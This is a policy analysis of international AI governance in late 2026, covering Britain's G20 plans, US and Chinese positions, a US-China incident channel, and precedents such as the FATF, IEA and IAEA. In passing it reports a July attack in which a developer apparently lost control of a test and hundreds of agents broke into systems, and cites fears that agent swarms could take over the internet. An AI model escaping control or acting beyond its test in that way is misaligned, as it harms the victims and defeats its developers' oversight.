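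He supported his warning by citing a cyberattack that had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before. He said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI. He added that the country's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* notes that he gave no breakdown of those reports and that investigators had not established who was responsible for the attack. Even if he is right, the attack would be a case of people misusing AI, which belongs under the fourth safeguard, and not evidence that an AI system escaped control.

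Burnham conceded that the world could not wait a year for the summit. In the meantime he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The standards may prove more important than the compact, because governments could start using a good test or definition of an incident without waiting for 20 leaders to sign an agreement.

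The plan follows a precedent. Burnham told the UN that small G20 working groups had produced results after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles and each applied them at home. At the London summit of April 2009, under Gordon Brown, the G20 also established the Financial Stability Board, which agrees standards for banks and reviews whether its members follow them. The Board has no treaty behind it and cannot force anyone to comply. The G20 can therefore quickly create the kind of institution that might suit AI. But in 2009 banks had already failed, every large economy was in trouble, and the leaders wanted to be seen acting together, whereas much of the damage that Burnham describes has not happened yet.

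The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia could each block the compact. Only five of the G20's 19 member countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) were on the September call's launch list, along with the European Commission. In early December, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, described a British government caught between an American administration that resists international regulation and developers' increasingly alarming warnings. One senior official wanted something like a "coalition of the willing". Few people knew what form the compact would take. Burnham was expected to avoid any major move in Miami, where he takes over the G20 presidency from Donald Trump, and to begin private talks instead.

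### The American position

Trump has rejected foreign restraints on American AI and most domestic ones. In mid-September, according to Axios, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A week later, he denounced any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly. His June executive order had already ruled out compulsory licences.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September with the president. According to Report, it commits them to voluntary safety measures and has no formal enforcement mechanism. AP described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

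These tools are familiar from corporate finance, where they have some force because the law backs them. An American company that publishes false accounts can face prosecution, and its auditor can lose the right to practise. No equivalent standard exists for AI audits. If the companies also choose and pay their own auditors, the accord will have the same weakness that the Gujarat experiment found in factories. The accord does include Google, Meta and xAI, which did not sign the Paris declaration. Microsoft signed the Paris declaration but not the Washington accord, and only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both.

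The administration has also shown that it can control other countries' access to American models. It blocked Britain's AI Security Institute from getting early access until October, even though the institute is among the best-funded in the world and works closely with its American counterpart. Britain's testing system therefore needs the consent of both the developer and the American government. The same constraint could affect the September signatories' call for "sufficient" access for evaluators and Burnham's proposal for independent experts to check developers, because most of the models they would need to examine are American.

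The United States cooperates when it can choose the partner and the terms. Its testing centre belongs to the international network of institutes. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, attended the Paris meeting, although the United States did not sign. It also agreed to the infrastructure partnership Burnham wanted. These arrangements leave the American government free to withdraw and give foreign bodies no authority over American companies. Trump objects to binding commitments, which leaves room for common tests, shared warnings and perhaps a joint guideline, as long as the United States can decide for itself whether to take part in each.

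### China's position

In its official statements, the Chinese government accepts more of the September call than the US government does. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, stated that AI should always remain under human control and supported discussions within the UN on establishing an international institution to govern AI. Stubb and Støre asked UN members to explore such an institution nearly three years later.

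The rest of the Initiative calls for all countries, whatever their size or political system, to have an equal right to develop and use AI, and for developing countries to have a greater say in its governance. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back, an obvious reference to American limits on the sale of advanced chips. The kind of institution Beijing has in mind would put more pressure on the United States to share its chips than on Chinese developers to open their laboratories.

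China has since created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely seat. It has 29 founding signatories, about as many countries as have signed the Stubb and Støre call. It focuses on innovation, which makes it closer to the proposals for sharing AI's benefits than to the IAEA. That suits poorer governments that want capacity first, whereas the Western declarations have so far mostly offered them access to tests.

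China's earlier documents predate the September list, so they do not explain why China is absent from it. One plausible reason is the call's third request, because verification would mean that outsiders examine Chinese data centres, and a government that stresses sovereignty would want to know who they were. The call also came from two members of NATO, the American-led military alliance, and most of the call's first supporters were American allies.

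Since August 2023, China has had binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Like the EU's AI Act, these rules exempt research and development that has not led to a public service. So neither of the two large economies with binding national rules clearly covers accidents inside a developer's own tests, the kind that set off most of the diplomacy in the autumn of 2026.

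### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The most important agreement of September may be a modest one between the United States and China. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The US government said both sides had agreed to the name, but the Chinese statement of 26 September called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

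The difference in names may reflect a difference in subject. "Superintelligence" suggests a focus on future systems and loss of control, while "AI" could also cover anything else Beijing might want to raise, including chips. Officials from the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they issued no joint statement. Later that year, Biden and Xi reached an understanding on nuclear weapons that consisted of a single sentence on one narrow point.

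An incident channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other. If the victim of the July attack had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated agents breaking in from American computers, and could easily have taken it for an attack by the American state. A prompt message that a company had lost control of a test might have prevented retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971 despite their distrust, each promising to tell the other immediately about any accident or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

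The channel works only if the sending government knows what its companies are doing. In July, OpenAI itself took days to find out. The American government would need developers to report such events immediately, but its scheme for access to models is voluntary. The recipient also has to believe the message, but a state that had attacked could falsely claim that a company's agents had escaped.

The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA. The September announcements do not commit either side to limits on development, inspections or a common threshold. They do provide a forum for raising those subjects, the only one on frontier AI made up of just the two countries that build nearly all the leading models.

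### Who supports what

The governments' positions as they stood in early December 2026 differ most on whether there should be a new institution.

| Government | A new international institution | Standards | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the September call, 29 or 30 countries | Want UN members to explore one that sets standards and enables verification | Want common ones, with mandatory testing | Follow-up meetings, a possible pilot on incidents |
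| European Union | Commission president signed the call | Binding AI Act for models on the EU market | Member of the testing network |
| France and Japan | Paris text only: explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help | Common evaluation framework, no sanctions | Hosted or joined the Paris meeting |
| Britain | None proposed | Voluntary testing at home, four safeguards for the G20 | Wants a compact by November 2027 |
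| United States | Rejects global control | Voluntary accord with six companies | Dialogue with China, partnerships with allies |
| China | Supports UN discussion of one, and has founded a cooperation body | Binding rules for public services at home | Dialogue with the United States |

The signatories share one row in the table but hold a range of views. A leader who agrees to "explore" an institution may want inspectors or may only want to show courtesy to Norway. Canada, Finland and the Netherlands also signed the weaker Paris text, but they need not have changed their minds, since that text builds on the call. Governments' positions will become clearer when someone drafts a General Assembly resolution and each government has to say whether the new body could enter a data centre on its territory.

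### Which governments have offered money

None of the governments' joint texts pledges money for an international institution. The September signatories want every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but they don't specify an amount or say who would pay. The Paris declaration has no budget either. Guterres's proposed fund for poorer countries had no named donors as of late November.

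The governments that have committed money, including those of Britain, Canada and the United States, have spent it on their own institutes. Burnham's offer to lend the British institute's expertise to other countries comes closest to an international contribution. It could help a government without its own evaluators, but the institute has few people to spare, and a British government could withdraw the offer at any time.

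The signatories could afford more than they have offered. The 20 countries on the launch list together owe a little under a fifth of the UN's regular budget. If only those countries funded an agency with a budget the size of the IAEA's, about $500 million a year, and split the bill in proportion to their UN dues, Germany would owe roughly $160 million a year and Canada about $70 million. Germany's share would be slightly more than Britain now plans to spend each year on its own model testing.

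## Could an institution be built in time, and without the United States and China?

The countries that signed the September call could together afford an agency. It is less clear whether they could set one up soon enough, or whether it would achieve much without the United States and China, which host almost all the frontier developers. Most commentators base their arguments on earlier international bodies, which took from nine months to 17 years to set up.

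### How long earlier bodies took

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates oil reserves among importing countries, is new to this comparison. The times below run from the first formal proposal or the start of talks until the body or treaty began operating.

| Body or treaty | Proposal | In operation | Time taken | First use of its main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | July 1989, G7 summit | April 1990, first standards | 9 months | 2000, public list of countries |
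| IEA | December 1973, speech by Henry Kissinger | November 1974 | 11 months | 1991, joint release of oil |
| IPCC | May 1987, World Meteorological Organization | November 1988 | 18 months | 1990, first report |
| IAEA | December 1953, speech by President Eisenhower | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | 1962, first inspection |
| Montreal Protocol | January 1982, UN talks on ozone | January 1989 | 7 years | July 1989, limit on production |
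| Chemical Weapons Convention and OPCW | 1980, working group in Geneva | April 1997 | 17 years | 1997, inspections |

The three institutions set up fastest, the IEA, the FATF and the IPCC, were all hosted by existing organizations. The IEA and the FATF were based at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that already had offices and staff in Paris, and the IPCC relied on two UN agencies. The IEA and the FATF each began with only 16 members. Neither had to wait for parliaments, because the FATF has no treaty and the IEA's founders applied their agreement provisionally as soon as they had signed it. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, needed 65 ratifications to take effect and opened private factories to foreign inspectors.

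The bodies that were set up quickly began with modest powers. The Financial Action Task Force took 11 years to publish a list of countries that fell short of its standards, and the International Energy Agency's members first released oil jointly 17 years after the agency was proposed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons took a very long time to set up but sent out inspectors within weeks of opening.

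If the September 2026 call counts as the proposal for an AI institution, the institution would have written standards by June 2027 at the FATF's pace, or be working by August 2027 at the IEA's. It would open in May 2030 at the IAEA's pace and in 2043 at the OPCW's. Dario Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends in September 2027. Jacob Coxon expects a "large, large number of hacking incidents" next year, according to IBTimes UK. Britain's cyber security centre wants the country to be ready within two years for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If these warnings are even roughly right, an institution would have to resemble the FATF or the IEA to exist in time, and it would probably start without inspectors.

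The UN's work on cyberattacks is a discouraging precedent for a slower route. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. The next round of talks collapsed in 2017. The UN now has a permanent forum on the subject, but the norms remain voluntary.

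### Does a crisis have to come first?

In March 2026, four months before the attack on Hugging Face, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress might become possible only after a disaster. They think the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential models. In their view, better summits won't change that, but a crisis might, because it gives leaders a reason to act quickly and weakens the people who can normally block a decision.

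They add that a crisis does not guarantee that an institution will be built, and they compare three crises. The 2008 financial crisis hurt every large economy at once, regulators understood how it spread, and finance ministries and central banks already had the means to respond. The crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and to stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators also began scoring the largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically gets closer supervision. A capability threshold for AI could also trigger closer supervision automatically, without a new negotiation for each model.

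The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its defences afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 was by far the worst of the three, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths, but it also led to few lasting international mechanisms. Governments disputed where the disease came from and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

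The size of a disaster therefore seems to matter less than whether it hurts the major powers equally, whether people agree on the cause, whether officials trust the experts, and whether a suitable body already exists. Three cases are too few to prove this, but it is more useful than the usual claim that governments act only after a catastrophe.

The July attack falls short on most of these points. It harmed one company. Investigators soon established what had happened, but people still disagreed about what it meant. Yann LeCun blamed bad engineering, and President Trump called fears about AI's risks a hoax, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. No international body had a mandate to respond. By early December, some national measures had followed but no binding global rule, as Wilkinson and colleagues would have expected. This is only weak support for their view, since few people expected a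 treaty within five months.

One objection, which Wilkinson and colleagues accept, is that rules made in a panic can be bad. The UN acted quickly but carelessly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within 17 days, the Security Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism. It also expanded a list of people whose money all countries had to freeze, and for years it gave them no independent way to challenge their inclusion. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the freeze on one Saudi businessman's assets because he had never had a fair hearing. A smaller example involving AI is June's American order against Anthropic, which was aimed at foreign users but led to an 18-day shutdown for everyone.

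The other objection is that the first real crisis may be irreparable. If a serious but repairable AI disaster is five times as likely in any given year as an irreparable one, the chance that the irreparable one comes first is one in six. If the two are equally likely, the chance is one in two. Nobody knows the true ratio, but a government that plans to learn from the first disaster is accepting this risk. Even after a repairable disaster, setting up a new body at the IEA's pace would take most of a year, and the danger would continue in the meantime.

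Chatham House recommends preparing now, so that governments have sensible measures ready when they need them. Governments would draft treaties in advance, agree on "red lines", give AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies, and rehearse ways to shut a model down. The response to Chernobyl supports this advice. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted a treaty that required them to report nuclear accidents that could cross borders. They managed this in five months partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting and emergency help in the two years before the accident.

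*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same case using the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Countries around the Pacific had shared tsunami warnings since the 1960s, but the Indian Ocean got its own system only in 2006, after about 230,000 people had died. AI has no international body responsible for coordinating a response to a crisis, no common reporting format and no technical team on standby.

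Preparation takes few resources and is worth doing whether or not governments need a crisis to act, but it may produce less than its supporters hope. Wilkinson and colleagues would leave questions about enforcement and national sovereignty until a crisis makes governments ready to approve the draft. Those are the questions governments disagree on, so a treaty drafted in advance could lack its most important clauses when the crisis comes.

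### Starting with the countries that are willing

A group of willing countries could begin without a crisis and without waiting for the rest. In IPS Journal, Gabriela Ramos writes that when crises struck during her years at the OECD, governments "focused on the problem at hand" and on what a new body had to do. Her examples are the IEA, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s; the FATF; and a much broader OECD group that tackles corporate tax avoidance. She wants governments to approach AI the same way, settling the tasks first and then the expertise and budget. She doesn't say a few countries should go first, but the IEA and the FATF both began with a few countries.

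She also suggests a voting rule that would suit a small group. Under the OECD's treaty against bribery, members approve an assessment of a country by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block it alone, though other members can still block it to protect an ally. Ramos also sees a practical problem in deciding who countries would send. The committee that sets standards for banks works because each member sends an official with much the same job, but few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies.

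The IEA is a useful precedent for the September signatories. In 1973 Arab oil producers cut supplies to countries that supported Israel. The importers could not make the producers sell, so they agreed to hold reserves and share oil in an emergency. The September signatories mostly import their AI, and they had their own supply shock this summer, when the US government temporarily limited access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 (Chatham House, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, 2026). An AI version of the IEA could pool computing power, keep tested open models in reserve and help members through an attack or a cut-off. It would make its members safer, but it could not control how OpenAI runs its tests, just as the IEA could not control Saudi oil wells. Unlike the IEA, it would also not have the United States as its leading member.

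The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a closer match in that respect. Canada proposed it in October 1996, 122 countries signed 14 months later, and it took effect in March 1999 without the United States, China or Russia. Members have since destroyed more than 50 million mines, and trade in them has almost stopped even among countries that stayed out. So a coalition can change behaviour without the largest powers. But the treaty's members were giving up their own weapons, whereas most of the September signatories have no frontier model to give up. The ban has also weakened as members felt more threatened. Finland, whose president co-wrote the September call, left it in January 2026 because of the danger from Russia.

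### What a coalition could withhold

Governments can influence developers most easily by setting conditions on access to their markets. A developer that earned a quarter of its revenue in the coalition's countries would accept any rule that cost it less than leaving, which would easily include outside tests at a few million dollars each. It would not accept a pause long enough for rivals to take more than a quarter of its customers worldwide. It could also launch a model elsewhere first, as companies already do with products that raise legal questions in Europe. A coalition could therefore use its market to get products tested, but probably not to slow the race to build advanced AI.

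Europe's experience supports this. Wilkinson and colleagues report that other countries have not copied the EU's AI rules as they copied some of its earlier laws, and that critics accuse the EU of regulating an industry in which it has little stake. Governments have other things that developers want. In Mail & Guardian, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah lists energy, public research, government contracts and subsidies, and proposes that governments offer them only to companies that accept independent evaluation and report incidents. Governments could do this without a treaty, though a country competing for a data centre will be tempted to ask for less than its neighbour.

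Chip-making equipment looks like the strongest source of leverage, because ASML is Dutch and the Netherlands signed the September call. Germany, another signatory, makes the mirrors and lasers in ASML's most advanced machines. If the two countries refused to export the machines or to service those already installed, chip production would eventually suffer everywhere. But the installed machines would keep working for some time, and the millions of AI chips already in use would be unaffected. The Netherlands also can't act alone, because an ASML subsidiary in California supplies the light source for the most advanced machines, which gives the US government a say.

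The sanction would also hit Taiwan and South Korea first, and neither is on the September launch list. Such a measure works slowly. China has never been able to buy ASML's most advanced machines, yet in July a Chinese company released Kimi K3, which Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) calls a powerful new model. The United States is drawing the makers of chip equipment into its own arrangements, including Pax Silica, which Wilkinson and colleagues describe as cooperation based on secure supply chains and economic advantage instead of shared values.

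Talent gives a coalition some influence, but most of that talent is in Britain, which did not sign at the launch. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many of its staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said "many other countries" wanted to learn from the institute after it tested Anthropic's Mythos in April, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But this influence lasts only as long as developers keep sharing their models and the best testers turn down better-paid jobs.

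Data centres give these countries the least leverage for now. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the EU's share of AI computing power at about 5%, and Reuters reports that five American companies control about 70% of the world's total. If every country except the United States and China refused to host frontier training, about 90% of the computing power would remain available. The Korea Times suggests that middle powers pool their resources. Five per cent of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips is about a million, enough in theory for six training runs of the size in the earlier example, but those chips are spread among many owners, some of them American, and are already in use. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough thinks Britain could narrow the gap by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its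 data centres. That would take years and add another competitor to the race.

### Why Washington and Beijing matter

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board. A treaty without those two countries would cover about a tenth of the world's large AI clusters, and the next incident like July's would almost certainly begin outside it.

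Others emphasize one of the two countries. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Google DeepMind, says that Europe will have to follow the American lead. The Indian Express argues that a regime cannot succeed without China, because businesses across Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Rules for Western developers would not cover those models.

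enikos.gr, citing Politico, says that Burnham will need the approval of both governments, and of an industry as powerful as a state. It compares his plan with the coalition of countries that has spent nearly two years preparing a post-war security arrangement for Ukraine that still doesn't exist. The Guardian's Robert Booth, quoted by The Week, prefers the example of Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister who mediated between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan did help to bring about the 1963 test ban, but by then both sides wanted one, and Britain had nuclear weapons of its own to test.

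A treaty can also be written to take effect only once the leading powers join, so that other countries aren't bound without them. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. A similar rule based on computing power could not be met without the United States, which has about 75% of the world's total, but could be met without China, which has about 15%. A 90% threshold would require both.

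The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests shows the danger of such a clause. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, so it is still not in force after 30 years. Yet the organisation that prepares for it runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. It can't send inspectors until the treaty takes effect. An AI body could likewise begin with whatever works without the leading powers' consent, but it could do much less, because instruments on other continents can detect an underground explosion, while almost nothing about an agent's behaviour inside a company's computers is visible from abroad.

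Some functions of an international institution depend less on the United States and China than others. Other countries can share incident reports, train evaluators and agree on testing methods on their own, and victims can report an attack even if the attacker's government won't. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) likewise finds near-term cooperation most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and shared categories of risk, because none of them requires anyone to reveal sensitive details. But no one can inspect or stop a training run without the cooperation of the government where it takes place. A coalition's work on reporting, training and testing would still make a later agreement with Washington and Beijing easier, provided its standards are good enough for them to adopt.

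### The UN or a smaller club

The club that could move fastest is also the one that countries outside it have most reason to fear. The FATF's 16 founding members were almost all rich. When it published its first blacklist in 2000, all 15 places on it were non-members that had not helped write the standards. IMF researchers estimated in 2021 that being put on the FATF's "grey list" reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP. Poorer countries also suffered from the 2008 financial crisis but had little influence on the rules that followed, according to Wilkinson and colleagues.

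Ohemeng-Boamah therefore wants African governments to insist on a strong UN role. He argues that a system shaped by the largest powers and companies would reproduce the inequalities that AI is supposed to overcome. He asks for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, compatible safety tests, money for regulators and a formal voice for countries without frontier laboratories. He also wants emergency measures, such as suspending a system or revoking its access, to be tested in advance. He doesn't want a "cumbersome world regulator", so his proposal is less ambitious than some of the clubs' proposals. African countries hold 54 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, but only two of the 20 countries on the September launch list, Kenya and South Africa, are African.

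The UN's weakness is its need for consensus, which Wilkinson and colleagues warn tends to leave only what the least willing member will accept. Very broad meetings have a similar problem even without a vote. After the New Delhi summit, Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights group, complained that the programme touched on nearly every AI topic and was too fragmented to build a coalition around any of them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the UN's Dialogue can't offset American and Chinese dominance but can play a smaller role by linking existing efforts and developing shared safety baselines.

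A small group could start the work and still answer much of the African objection. It could reserve seats for countries without frontier developers from the first day, pay their travel and staff costs, and report to the General Assembly every year. It could also promise not to penalise any country that had no seat when it wrote the rules. The group would then lack, at least at first, the FATF's main source of power over outsiders, which is its blacklist. But the FATF had no blacklist for its first ten years, and the developers whose behaviour matters most are not in the countries a blacklist would hurt.
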